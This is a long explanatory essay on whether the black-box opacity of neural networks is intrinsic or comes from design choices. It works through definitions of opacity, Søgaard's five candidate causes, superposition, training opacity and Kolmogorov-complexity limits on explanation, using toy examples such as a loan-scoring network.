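# Is the black-box problem in deep learning intrinsic to the models or a result of design choices?

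## What does it mean to call a neural network a black box?

The black-box problem in deep learning is the difficulty of finding out why a neural network gives the answers it does. A neural network is a mathematical function whose details a computer works out from examples, and deep learning builds such functions with many successive stages of calculation. These networks recognise faces, translate between languages and write computer code. Anyone with access to a network can see its inputs and outputs, but often even its makers cannot explain why it produced a particular output. People therefore call it a black box, an engineering term for a device that its users know only by its inputs and outputs.

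Some researchers think the difficulty of understanding neural networks comes with the size and complexity that make them accurate, while others think developers could build models that people can follow and mostly choose not to. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because "black box" refers to several different situations, some of which have little to do with neural networks.

### How a network computes and learns

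*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) uses a bank's loan-scoring system as its running example. The system takes in an applicant's personal data and estimates the risk that the applicant will not repay. Suppose a toy version has three inputs, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and one applicant's values are 0.2 for income, 0.5 for existing debt and 0.3 for years at the current address.

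These numbers form the input layer. Connections carry them to a second layer of units, which engineers call neurons, and each connection has a number of its own, its weight. A neuron multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds up the products (usually with a constant, left out here) and puts the sum through a fixed rule, the activation function. One common rule keeps positive sums as they are and turns negative sums into zero. With two neurons and some made-up weights, the arithmetic runs:

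- Neuron 1: (−1 × 0.2) + (1 × 0.5) + (2 × 0.3) = 0.9
- Neuron 2: (2 × 0.2) + (−2 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.3) = 0.3
- Output: (2 × 0.9) + (−1.5 × 0.3) = 1.35

A final function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts the raw score z = 1.35 to a value between 0 and 1. The result is 0.794, Zednik's figure for a high-risk applicant. Layers between the input and output are called hidden layers, and a network with more than one counts as deep. Networks in practical use repeat the same arithmetic through many layers, and the largest have billions of weights.

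Training is the procedure that sets the weights. Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the standard version in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. Developers first fix the architecture, which is the number and arrangement of neurons, and give the weights starting values. They then run the network on past applicants whose repayment records they have. A loss function measures how far each output is from the correct answer. If the applicant above repaid, the correct answer was 0, and the squared loss is 0.794² ≈ 0.63.

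Next, the learning algorithm calculates a slope for each weight, which is how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. It then uses gradient descent to move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: new weight = old weight − step size × slope. For the weight of 2 between neuron 1 and the output, the slope is about 0.23, so a step size of 0.1 lowers the weight to about 1.98. The algorithm updates all the weights at once and repeats this over thousands or millions of examples, until the loss stops falling. Finally, the developers test the network on loans that they kept out of the training data.

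Nobody at the bank chose the value 1.98, because developers don't set the final values of the weights. As Zednik points out, they choose the kind of model, the learning algorithm and the examples, so they do not fully determine how the system solves its problem. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models in the same way, saying that engineers design the rules of training, but the result is a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher.

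An engineer can still print every weight, but the toy network shows why that may not help. Raising the applicant's income from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the raw score by 0.5. If a second applicant differs only in having more debt, 0.8 instead of 0.5, the sum at neuron 2 is negative, so the neuron outputs zero and the same rise in income lowers the raw score by only 0.2. No single weight is "the effect of income", because that effect depends on the other inputs. A patient reader can work out all the cases by hand with eight weights, but nobody can with a billion.

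It is also unclear whether the weights are the right thing to look at. Zednik notes that many networks form high-level representations of their subject matter that do not correspond to individual weights, and that knowing these representations would explain far more than knowing the weights. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg making a similar point. A computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape, and a reader would still not know where in it to find turbulence or temperature.

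Stein and Raidl distinguish between the opacity of the patterns that the finished network encodes ("prediction opacity") and the opacity of the training that produced it ("learning opacity"). They argue that some learning opacity may be irreducible, since training depends sensitively on the starting weights, feeds its own results back into the next step and varies with the data, and removing those traits would change how such systems learn. Their argument supports an intrinsic limit on understanding the training, not necessarily the finished network. A long computer search can end in a short rule that anyone can read, so a person may understand a product without being able to retrace how it was made.

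### Secrecy, expertise and scale

A person can fail to understand the bank's model for quite different reasons. Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification, summarised in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026), lists three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the scale and complexity of the computation.

The opacity comes from secrecy when the bank tells a rejected applicant only that "the system has decided". Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, calls this "shallow opacity" when the bank could find out the reason if it wanted to. If the bank handed over the file of weights, most applicants couldn't understand it. Burrell calls this technical illiteracy, and a hired expert might help. But if the network is large, the expert and the bank's own engineers may not understand it either. Size is only part of the difficulty. Greif, in *Models,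 Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, reports Burrell's point that the demands of mathematical optimisation and human interpretability conflict in machine learning. Gradient descent minimises a loss function, which ordinarily has no term for readability.

Scale and lack of expertise are harder to separate than the classification suggests. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) observe that people who can follow every step can still fail because there are too many steps. They also observe that developers who retrain a system every few weeks may replace it before anyone finishes reviewing it.

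Secrecy is easy to distinguish from opacity. Here, "opacity" means that a given person cannot understand a model's workings even with full access to it, and "secrecy" means withholding the model or its details from outsiders. A three-line scoring rule in the bank's safe is secret but easy to understand, while a network with a billion published weights is still opaque to most people.

### Opaque to whom?

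Most philosophers who write on the subject start from a definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008). Under this definition, a process is opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik explains a relevant element as one that X could cite to explain the output or some other step.

On this definition, a model is opaque to a particular person, so the same loan system can be clear to a clerk and opaque to a regulator. The clerk who enters applications needs to know the format for dates of birth, and the employee who decides on the loan needs to know that 0.794 means high risk. The applicant wants to know which factors led to the refusal. The regulator wants to know whether a foreign birthplace raises the score, and the engineer needs to know what to change inside the system to prevent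 that.

In the strict sense, a property is intrinsic if a thing has it regardless of anything else, as a stone has its mass. Carter (2024), in *Imagine This*, therefore concludes that opacity is not intrinsic to a model, because it varies from person to person. Stopping there would settle the dispute by definition, without teaching us anything about neural networks.

Humphreys also has a stronger notion. A process is *essentially* opaque to X if X could not know all its relevant elements, "given the nature of X". This opacity is still relative to X, just as a stone is too heavy only relative to human strength. But if a stone is too heavy for anyone to lift, the reason is its weight, not who is lifting it. Opacity can be intrinsic to a model in a similar, workable sense if the model's own features would prevent any human from knowing all its relevant elements, even with full access, proper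 training, realistic amounts of time and the best tools available.

One reason the definition mentions a time is that tools improve. Zednik reads the impossibility in Humphreys as a practical one that depends on time, money and computing power, so better methods of analysis can reduce a model's opacity without changing its weights. Some claims of opacity "in principle" are weaker than they sound because they also depend on what is currently known. Wood and Rebera count a system as opaque in principle when, among other things, nobody yet knows the mathematics that governs it, though someone may later work it out. To call a system "deeply opaque" in Müller's sense is a much stronger claim, and harder to prove, because it means that even experts making their best efforts cannot possibly remove the opacity.

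Whether a network is opaque also depends on what counts as its "relevant elements", which Humphreys lets vary with the kind of process. If every weight is relevant, every large network is opaque to every human being, but only in the trivial sense that, like a telephone directory, it contains more items than anyone can know. If a few dozen higher-level representations would be enough to explain the outputs, whether people can understand a large network is an open empirical question. People who seem to disagree about networks sometimes disagree only about which elements are relevant.

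### Building a readable model, or explaining an unreadable one

The bank could respond to the problem in two ways. The first is to use an inherently interpretable model, which is built under constraints so that people can directly follow some stated part of its computation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the best-known advocate of this approach, describes such models as "constrained in model form" in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). For the bank, this might be a points card that assigns two points for debts above half a year's income and one for less than two years at the same address, with refusal at three points. An applicant could check the result by hand. Rudin acknowledges that interpretability has no all-purpose definition and comes in degrees. For example, a guarantee that extra debt never lowers the risk score makes a model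 interpretable in that respect, but perhaps in no other.

Or the bank could keep its network and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the network's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Some methods fit a simpler model to the network's outputs. Others work back through the network's layers to calculate how much each input contributed to the result. For images, they show these contributions as a heatmap over the pixels.

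Rudin objects that explanations of this sort can be unfaithful, meaning that they don't match what the model computes. A simple model that agrees with the network on 90% of applicants is wrong about the other 10%. Even perfect agreement would not be enough, because two models can reach the same outputs from different inputs. If the network uses income and debt, and both correlate closely with postcode, a rule about postcodes may reproduce its decisions very well without describing how the network makes them. Applicants would then wrongly believe that the bank had turned them down because of where they live.

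A post-hoc explanation can be incomplete without being false. It may be true that an applicant's debt raised a particular score, even though saying so doesn't reproduce the whole network. Rudin therefore goes too far in arguing that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong" because a completely faithful one would be the original model. Some explanations may still be unfaithful, and researchers have to measure that risk for each method.

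It also matters whether an explanation covers one decision or the whole model. An applicant usually wants to know which facts counted against them and what would have changed the outcome. A regulator asks about the model as a whole, for instance whether it ever penalises a foreign birthplace. An answer to the applicant's question can be correct and still mislead the regulator. In the toy network, "a rise of 0.1 in income lowers the raw score by 0.5" is true of the first applicant and false of the second. With the points card, both the applicant and the regulator can find their answers, because the card shows the whole model.

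### Four claims in one dispute

When people argue over whether the black box is intrinsic, they may be defending or attacking any of four claims:

- (a) For some tasks, any accurate model must be opaque.
- (b) Any network of great size is opaque.
- (c) Ordinary training yields opaque networks although equally good interpretable ones exist.
- (d) Outsiders cannot see in because the owner will not let them.

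Applied to lending, claim (a) means that no model accurate enough for the bank is interpretable. Claim (c) means that at least one is, but the bank's usual training procedure produces a different one. The two claims can't both be true of the same task, though (c) could hold for loans and (a) for translation. One sufficiently accurate points card would disprove (a) for lending, but even a hundred failed attempts to write one would not prove it. Rudin, who has worked in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, reports never having found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box. Her experience is strong evidence for data in tables with meaningful columns, and weaker evidence for images or language.

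Wood and Rebera write that sufficiently large models are practically impossible to understand, though size is only one of at least five features that philosophers have blamed for opacity. Their claim is about networks, not the tasks networks perform. Even if they are right, the bank may not need an opaque model, because a small one might predict repayment just as well.

The way developers train a network affects how easily people can understand it. OpenAI trained language models with most of their weights fixed at zero and found, for some simple behaviours, small groups of connections that people could understand and that were enough to produce the behaviour. However, at a given model size, networks with more zeros were less capable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the conference paper on this work, also reports that keeping such models interpretable beyond tens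 of millions of non-zero weights remains a challenge.

Under claims (a) and (b), opacity is intrinsic to the task and to the large network, respectively. If (a) holds for lending, a bank that wants accuracy cannot avoid opacity. If only (b) holds, the bank could have used something other than a large network. In that case, an engineer at the bank who says nobody could understand the network and a critic who says the bank chose to use it can both be right.

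Under claim (c), opacity is a design choice, but Doboszewski and Elder point out that an equally accurate interpretable model can take considerable specialist work to set up, so a bank may knowingly choose the opaque model because it is cheaper. Claim (d) also describes a choice, but one about access, and it can be true of any model, including the points card. A court could end the secrecy by ordering the bank to publish the model. If the model is a network with a billion weights, the applicant would then have the file but still not know why the bank refused the application.

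## Which features of a neural network make it hard to understand?

Facchini and Termine describe a "received view" among people who develop explanation methods that opacity is an intrinsic property of machine-learning systems. On this view, opacity results from the systems' complexity and from their sub-symbolic nature, which means they compute with numbers that don't stand for anything a person could name. These two causes call for different remedies. Naming every neuron would not help much if the problem is the amount of arithmetic.

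### Testing one property at a time

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, its inputs lead to its outputs. It is *training-opaque* if they cannot say how the training data produced its weights. A doctor may likewise explain a cancer diagnosis in two ways, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by citing earlier patients who had the same symptoms and turned out to have cancer.

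Various authors have blamed five common properties of deep networks for one or both kinds of opacity. Søgaard concludes that only two of these are enough on their own to cause opacity.

| Property | What it means in a network | Enough for inference opacity? | Enough for training opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Millions or billions of weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Values vary smoothly instead of switching between a few settings | No | No |
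| Nonlinearity | The output does not change in proportion to the input | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Hidden neurons have no set meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training adjusts the weights after each small batch of data | No | Yes, if the order of the batches affects the result |

Søgaard reaches these verdicts by adding one of the properties to a model that people already understand and checking whether the model becomes opaque. Removing a property from a deep network would be a worse test, because even if that property makes networks opaque, a second cause could keep this one opaque without it.

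One of the starting models is a decision tree, a series of if-then questions. Søgaard's example puts red cylinders and blue boxes in class 1, and red boxes and blue cylinders in class 0. The other starting model is Naive Bayes, which counts how often each feature occurs in each class and combines the resulting probabilities. Suppose the two classes are equally common, and boxes make up 90% of class 1 and 50% of class 0. A box then belongs to class 1 with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64, and a cylinder with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17.

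The tree and Naive Bayes are both easy to follow. Yet the tree is nonlinear, since no weighted sum of colour and shape reproduces its answers, and Naive Bayes works with continuous probabilities. This suggests that neither property is enough to make a model hard to understand.

A critic might reply that people can follow one nonlinear step but not a sequence of them. Søgaard offers a sequence of two:

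- Step 1: if x is above 30, f = 3x + 4; otherwise f = x.
- Step 2: if f is above 15, g = 4f + 3; otherwise g = x.

An input of 10 goes through both steps unchanged. Step 1 leaves 20 as it is, but step 2 turns it into 4 × 20 + 3 = 83. For an input of 40, step 1 gives 3 × 40 + 4 = 124 and step 2 gives 4 × 124 + 3 = 499. Together, the two steps give x for inputs up to 15, 4x + 3 for inputs above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 for anything larger. Søgaard presents the steps as ReLUs, the activation functions that turn negative sums into zero. The resemblance is loose, because step 1's output jumps from 30 to about 94 as x passes 30, and a real ReLU has no jumps. A much longer sequence would still be too hard for most readers to follow, and Søgaard attributes that difficulty to its length, which is a form of size.

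A similar argument applies to hidden neurons, which compute intermediate quantities that don't by themselves make a model hard to understand. Physicists multiply volume by density to get mass, then multiply mass by velocity to get momentum. Mass is easy to understand even though it is an intermediate quantity here, and a small decision tree that used it would still be readable.

Size can make a model's decisions hard to understand even when its parts are simple. Some researchers would deny that a Naive Bayes model with a million features is opaque, because a reader can look up any single probability. Søgaard responds with the example of a model that sorts film reviews. A positive review of 50 words may contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a review of 100 words may contain eight and four. "These eight words outweigh those four" is a crude but usable explanation. As reviews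 get longer, the words that matter soon exceed what anyone can hold in short-term memory, and often no small subset of them decides the outcome. The model is still not training-opaque, because each of its probabilities is a simple count over the data.

Training opacity arises when the trained model depends on the order of its training examples. For example, a model might have one weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each correct answer. If the answers arrive as 1 and then 0, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to 0.25. If they arrive as 0 and then 1, it stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5. Naive Bayes would store 0.5 either way, because one of the two answers is positive. According to Søgaard, even a network with two weights is training-opaque if thousands of examples have changed each weight and nobody recorded their order. Some step-by-step training methods don't depend on order. ID5R,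 for instance, builds a decision tree step by step but guarantees the same tree for any order of examples.

A network's history does not affect how hard it is to understand. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained network, the resulting network would be just as hard to understand as the trained one.

### Why size matters more in some models than in others

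Adding properties one at a time cannot reveal causes that work only in combination. Søgaard anticipates this objection and replies that many deep networks lack one of the five properties, since some have no nonlinear activation functions and others use weights with only two possible values. Søgaard also points to online random forests, which are collections of decision trees updated as data arrive. They are large, instrumental and incremental, yet people usually consider them transparent. This example fits badly with the rest of the argument, because a large forest ought to be inference-opaque if size is enough. Søgaard's better evidence is that the literature seems to contain no small model that is inference-opaque. Søgaard proposes that none exists, calling this a "bold empirical hypothesis", and admits to having no proof that size is the only cause.

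The reply does not account for how much the effect of size depends on nonlinearity. In the loan network of the previous section, the effect of income varied from one applicant to another because an activation function switched one neuron off. Without activation functions, a unit of income would change every applicant's raw score by (2 × −1) + (−1.5 × 2) = −5. A unit of debt would add 5, and a unit of years at the same address would subtract 0.5. These three numbers would replace all eight weights. Even a billion weights could be replaced this way, since any purely linear network with three inputs and one output is equivalent to three numbers and at most a constant. The number of weights is therefore a poor measure of opacity. Opacity depends instead on the length of the shortest description that gives the same outputs, and nonlinear steps prevent a deep network from being reduced to a short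 one. Søgaard comes close to this point in a footnote acknowledging that some architectures may need a million parameters to express what others express in a thousand.

Zerilli's *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* identifies another advantage of linearity by distinguishing fathomable models from intelligible ones. A linear model with few inputs is fathomable because a person can take it in all at once. A long linear model is not, but it is still intelligible because a person can inspect it piece by piece. Søgaard objects that a nonlinear rule can also be easy for anyone to follow, and gives an example built on the Naive Bayes model above. The rule reports "confident" if the probability is over 0.8 or under 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise, so it gives "confident" for cylinders and "not confident" for boxes.

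The claim Søgaard quotes is that linear models are intelligible. The rule is not a counterexample to that, although it would refute the claim that only linear models are intelligible. Zerilli's distinction also explains why researchers hesitate to call a giant Naive Bayes model opaque. Nobody can survey the whole model, but each part can be understood on its own, whereas the parts of a deep network can be understood only together.

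Even a network with a few hundred weights can be hard to understand. *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety theory group, is a collection of tiny networks. The best-studied ones read a series of numbers one at a time and then output the position of the second-largest. The version for two numbers has ten weights. Its behaviour divides into six cases, much like the three in Søgaard's example, and the researchers worked through them all to derive the error rate of about 1 in 13,000 from the weights. They think they more or less understand the version for three numbers, which has 32 weights. They have not fully explained the version for ten numbers, which has 16 hidden neurons and 432 weights and is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many cases to work through, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps.

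They did make some progress, finding that one neuron approximately tracks the largest number so far and that others track the largest number with one position left out. Comparing such values identifies both the largest number and the runner-up. In the series 3, 9, 7, for example, leaving out the 9 gives a maximum of 7, while leaving out either of the others still gives 9. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. However, they could not match most of the trained network's neurons to parts of the handmade one, and 11 of the 16 neurons are mostly too densely connected to analyse in the same way.

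ARC's standard is demanding: an explanation has to let someone deduce the network's accuracy from its weights, and it counts as full understanding only if the deduction rests on few unexplained coincidences. The 432-weight network may be partly transparent by Søgaard's looser definition, so it does not refute the hypothesis about small models. But it suggests that a network would have to be very small to be easy to understand. Søgaard describes conventional spam filters as having hundreds or thousands of parameters, and a Naive Bayes filter with 432 probabilities would be much easier to understand than this network.

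ARC's researchers can trace every calculation in the network, but this falls far short of understanding it. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular machine with particular data. Creel argues that an observer can follow each neuron's response to an image in a small network and still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. In a complex program, Creel adds, even checking every step by hand would not be enough, because the checker might not see how the steps interact.

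Søgaard counts both inference and training opacity as failures of functional transparency, so the five-property test does not cover the other kinds of transparency in Creel's scheme. A short, readable program can still produce a baffling result on a particular run, for example because a cosmic ray flipped a stored bit, as happens in the computers of balloon-borne telescopes. Some courts use risk scores that rely on past arrests, and nobody can find the racial skew in those arrests by reading the scoring code.

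Søgaard discusses a further distinction, drawn by the philosopher Florian Boge, between how a network changes in response to data and "what was learned". An engineer might understand every step from an applicant's debts to a score of 0.794 and still not know which regularity in borrowers' lives the network relies on. Boge holds that this opacity about what was learned is unique to deep networks. Søgaard notes that people commonly attribute inference opacity to other learning methods too, so if Boge is right, the two kinds of opacity cannot be quite the same. The five-property test cannot settle that disagreement, because it concerns how readable the model is, and Boge's question is partly about the world the data describe.

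### Superposition

ARC's hand-built network needs 22 hidden neurons, six more than the trained one. The two are not equally accurate, so the comparison is only suggestive. In general, though, a trained network may be less tidy than a person's design because it often has more useful features than neurons. A feature is any property of the input that helps with the task. When features outnumber neurons, the network can spread several features over the same neurons, which researchers call superposition. Søgaard mentions a 2022 proposal by Elhage and colleagues that networks encode concepts this way.

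Suppose that a network has only two neurons in which to record whether a photograph shows a dog, a car or a tree. The values of two neurons define a point on a flat surface, and the network can give each feature its own direction on that surface, with 120 degrees between them:

- Dog: (1, 0)
- Car: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Tree: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores a photograph as the sum of the directions for the features it shows. To read a feature back, a later neuron multiplies each of the two stored values by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the products. A photograph of a dog alone gives 1 for dog, −0.5 for car and −0.5 for tree. A ReLU then sets the two negative values to zero, so the network recovers all three features exactly. A photograph of a dog and a car gives 0.5 for dog, 0.5 for car and −1 for tree, so both features remain at half strength after the ReLU. If a photograph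 shows all three, the directions cancel out and the stored values are the same as for a photograph with none of them.

Sharing neurons among features therefore helps when the features seldom occur together. If dogs, cars and trees each appear independently in 5% of photographs, two or more coincide in only about 0.7%. A network that reserved one of its two neurons for dogs and the other for cars would miss trees, which appear in 5% of photographs. The benefit increases with width, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

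As a result, single neurons no longer have a clear meaning. The first neuron in the example goes up for dogs and down for cars and trees, and no ordinary word describes that. Søgaard's comparison of hidden neurons with mass is too reassuring here, because physicists have a use for mass, while "dog minus half a car minus half a tree" exists only because the network had too few neurons to give each concept its own. A reader who knows the three directions can easily decode it, but in a real network nobody knows the directions in advance, and there may be a great many of them.

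Superposition also complicates the argument that size makes a network hard to understand. With a third neuron, the network could give each feature its own neuron and become easier to read, although it would have more weights. The packing in the example works only because a nonlinear step removes the false signals, so nonlinearity again contributes to opacity in a way that Søgaard's test would not detect.

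### Why training is hard to follow

Developers can save the starting weights and the sequence of batches and run the training again, but these records alone do not make the process understandable. Søgaard accepts that training is accessible in principle to someone with the full history, but estimates that a summary of it would have to cover at least m × n² interactions for n weights and m batches. With a million of each, that is 10^18 interactions.

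Stein and Raidl think that better records wouldn't be enough to solve the problem, since researchers already have complete access to the training process and still don't understand much of what happens in it. Their "learning opacity" is broader than Søgaard's training opacity and includes, for instance, why training sometimes stalls and how quickly the loss falls. They compare training to natural systems such as the weather. The weights are the state of the system, the learning algorithm is the law by which it changes, and the training data is its surroundings. They attribute the difficulty of understanding training to three characteristics.

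In some systems, a small change in the starting values can greatly change the result. Biologists use the rule "new x = 4x(1 − x)" as a simple model of a changing population. Starting values of 0.51 and 0.52 lead after ten rounds to about 0.53 and 0.996. Stein and Raidl argue that in neural networks, the exact starting weights matter less than the method for drawing them at random. They cite experiments by Glorot and Bengio in which changing only the method's settings changed the test error by up to 12%. In work by He and colleagues, a network failed to learn with one method but succeeded with another.

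**Feedback.** During training, each weight changes according to a gradient that depends on all the other weights, which are changing too. For simple physical systems, a formula can give the state at any later time. Researchers have struggled to find a usable equivalent for the individual weights of realistic networks, so they train networks and generalise from what they observe. This leaves their work open to the usual problems of statistics, including experiments that favour the hoped-for result and findings that other teams cannot reproduce.

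A network's behavior can be sensitive to small changes in its training data and to the order in which it sees that data. Bengio and colleagues trained a network on squares, circles and equilateral triangles before switching to more varied shapes, and its final performance depended on when they switched. Koh and Liang altered a single training image too slightly for a person to see, and the retrained model reversed its predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

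Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible. They suspect that attempts to reduce it "might be a pipe dream" unless developers build interpretable algorithms from the outset.

Most of their evidence is about prediction, though. In one of their examples, nobody can predict which side of a roof a ball balanced on the ridge will roll down, but afterwards anyone can see where it went and often why. *The Opacity of Descent*, a 2026 conference paper, similarly argues that researchers cannot foresee what kind of solution gradient descent will find and come to understand its properties only afterwards. The experiment by He and colleagues can also be seen as encouraging, since a better recipe fixed the failure. So even if some learning opacity is irreducible, the finished network may still be open to study.

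### Is the size necessary?

Developers choose how large to make a network, so opacity that comes from size is unavoidable only if no smaller network could do the same work. Søgaard cites evidence on both sides. Studies of how performance changes with scale indicate that high performance often requires large models. But researchers can often train a small network to imitate a large one closely, which suggests that the large one was bigger than its behaviour required.

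Søgaard describes the search for a readable substitute as the minimisation of a sum:

disagreement with the original model + λ × number of non-zero parameters in the substitute

The constant λ sets how heavily length is penalised. Raising it favours a shorter substitute that is less faithful to the original, but if λ is too low, the substitute may be too long to read. Similarly, cutting a summary of *The Lord of the Rings* from one page to half a page means leaving out more of the story.

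So far, shrinking networks has not come close to making them readable. Pruning, which deletes the least useful weights, can remove 19 out of every 20 with little loss of performance, but Søgaard points out that a network of a million weights would still have 50,000. *Small Models Solve Hard Puzzles* describes networks of 5 to 7 million parameters that beat larger competitors at puzzles such as Sudoku and mazes. Much of the competitors' size was evidently unnecessary for those puzzles, but the small networks are still more than ten thousand times the size of the network that ARC could not fully explain.

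A developer who wants a network to be both capable and readable therefore can't rely on making it smaller. A points card may be accurate enough for loan decisions and short enough to read, but no known method produces a good translation system that fits on a page. The remaining option is to keep the network large but organise it so that people can understand one part at a time, as researchers do when they train large models for interpretability.

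## Does mathematics set a limit on explaining complex models?

If the difficulty of understanding a network depends on the length of the shortest description that gives the same outputs, some networks may have no such description short enough for anyone to read, and better tools would not help with those. The computer scientist Shrisha Rao has tried to turn this idea into theorems, and other researchers have studied how hard it is to find a short explanation when one exists.

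### The shortest program

The Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov proposed measuring the complexity of a function by the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that computes it. A one-line program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but printing a record of a million coin tosses almost always takes a program about as long as the record. Switching to another programming language changes the measure by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages.

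Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation of a model f as a second function g that approximates it, and counts g as interpretable if its Kolmogorov complexity K(g) is at most k bits. The central quantity is the least error that any explanation of that length can achieve:

ε(k) = the smallest error between f and g, over all g with K(g) ≤ k

The error can be an average over the inputs or the largest error on any single input. Allowing longer explanations never increases the smallest achievable error, which reaches zero once k equals the model's complexity.

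According to Rao's "complexity gap theorem," any explanation much simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. This follows almost directly from the definition of a model's complexity as the length of the shortest program that computes it. If a 100-bit program agreed with the model on every input, the model's complexity would be at most 100 bits. The theorem guarantees only one disagreement, so it allows an explanation to match the model on 999,999 of a million loan applicants.

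### Most functions have no short description

A counting argument gives a stronger result. Suppose a bank records ten yes/no facts about each applicant. There are 2^10 = 1,024 possible applicants, and a lending policy approves or rejects each one, so there are 2^1,024 possible policies. There are only 2^101 − 1 programs of 100 bits or fewer (one of length zero, two of one bit, four of two bits and so on). Each program computes at most one policy, so fewer than one policy in 2^923 has a program that short.

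Allowing explanations to make some mistakes hardly helps. For any one explanation, the chance that a randomly chosen policy agrees with it on at least three-quarters of the applicants is at most e^−128, or about 2^−185. There are fewer than 2^101 explanations to try, so the chance that any of them agrees with the policy that often is below 2^−83.

Rao overstates the result by claiming that such failures persist for explanations almost as long as the full table of answers. An explanation could list the answers for half the applicants and give all the others whichever answer is more common among them. It would be right at least 75% of the time and take little more than half the table's length. Rao's proof holds only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length, or 184 bits in this example.

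The larger problem with the counting argument is that it applies mainly to functions that training could never produce. Banks don't use random policies, and no network could learn one, because seeing 512 of its answers reveals nothing about the other 512. A network that predicts well for new applicants must have learned some regularity.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured this preference for regularity on functions of seven binary inputs, of which there are 2^128. They set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which functions it computed. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, which they estimated from how far its table of outputs could be compressed. They also trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions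 fit the training inputs perfectly, and picking one of these at random gave test results no better than chance. The trained networks did far better than this when the target function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex.

Even a function that is far from random can be too complex for a person to understand. A translation system, for example, has to encode the vocabulary of two languages.

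The file of weights sets only an upper limit on the complexity of a network's function, as the purely linear network showed. No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) concludes that it has little practical use. Finding a short program equivalent to a network proves that its function is simple, but failing to find one, even after years of searching, does little to show that the function is complex.

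Researchers have substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) reports experiments on how far trained networks, including the Pythia family of language models, can be compressed. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that, for one class of networks, the smallest total weight needed to compute a function matches the function's Kolmogorov complexity up to a logarithmic factor. That result applies to the network with the smallest total weight, and ordinary training may produce one with a much larger total.

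### Smooth functions and local explanations

Many models are smooth, meaning that moving the inputs by a distance s changes the output by at most L × s for some fixed number L. Rao explains such a model by dividing the range of each input into equal parts and listing one output for every resulting cell. With ten parts per input, two inputs produce 100 cells, three produce 1,000 and ten produce 10 billion. For d inputs and a permitted error of δ, the length of the list grows in proportion to (L/δ)^d × log(L/δ). With ten inputs, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of cells by 1,024.

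A list is only one way to describe a function, so its length is an upper limit on what an explanation needs. Rao also gives a lower limit and takes it to confirm that the exponential growth is unavoidable, but that limit grows only in proportion to d. Counting again gives a better argument. A flat surface with a small bump in every cell, each pointing either up or down, can take 2^(number of cells) forms. These differ enough that no two can share an accurate description, so most need about one bit per cell. The exponential growth is real for most smooth functions, but some avoid it completely, such as the average of a thousand inputs, which can be described in one line.

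Real data also leave most cells empty. For example, few of the possible arrangements of pixels look like photographs. Rao shows that if 1,000 measurements vary in only about ten independent ways, and the explanation has to be accurate only on average over such data, the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000.

An explanation can also be local, covering only cases close to a particular one. If L is 2 and the permitted error is 0.05, a single number is accurate enough for every applicant within 0.025 of a given applicant, however many inputs there are. Rao extends this to larger neighbourhoods, claiming that the explanation's length grows only logarithmically with their radius. That part of the proof fails because it relies on a program that returns the right value for each small region without storing those values.

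The local result also shows a weakness in Rao's definition of an explanation. "Applicants almost identical to you also score about 0.79" qualifies because it is short and accurate, but it doesn't give a rejected applicant the reason for the score. "More debt never lowers the risk score" is informative and may be true of the whole model, yet it doesn't qualify because it can't be used to predict anyone's score. Rao's theorems limit how short a working copy of a model can be, but people who ask for an explanation often want something else. Other impossibility theorems apply to methods that score each input's contribution, and they belong with the evidence on those methods.

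### Capability, readability and error

Rao's most ambitious theorem is that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible error in those explanations. If capabilities are unrestricted, some model will be far more complex than the longest description a person can understand. By the complexity gap theorem, every explanation a person can understand will then differ from this model on some input, and Rao counts the difference as more than negligible.

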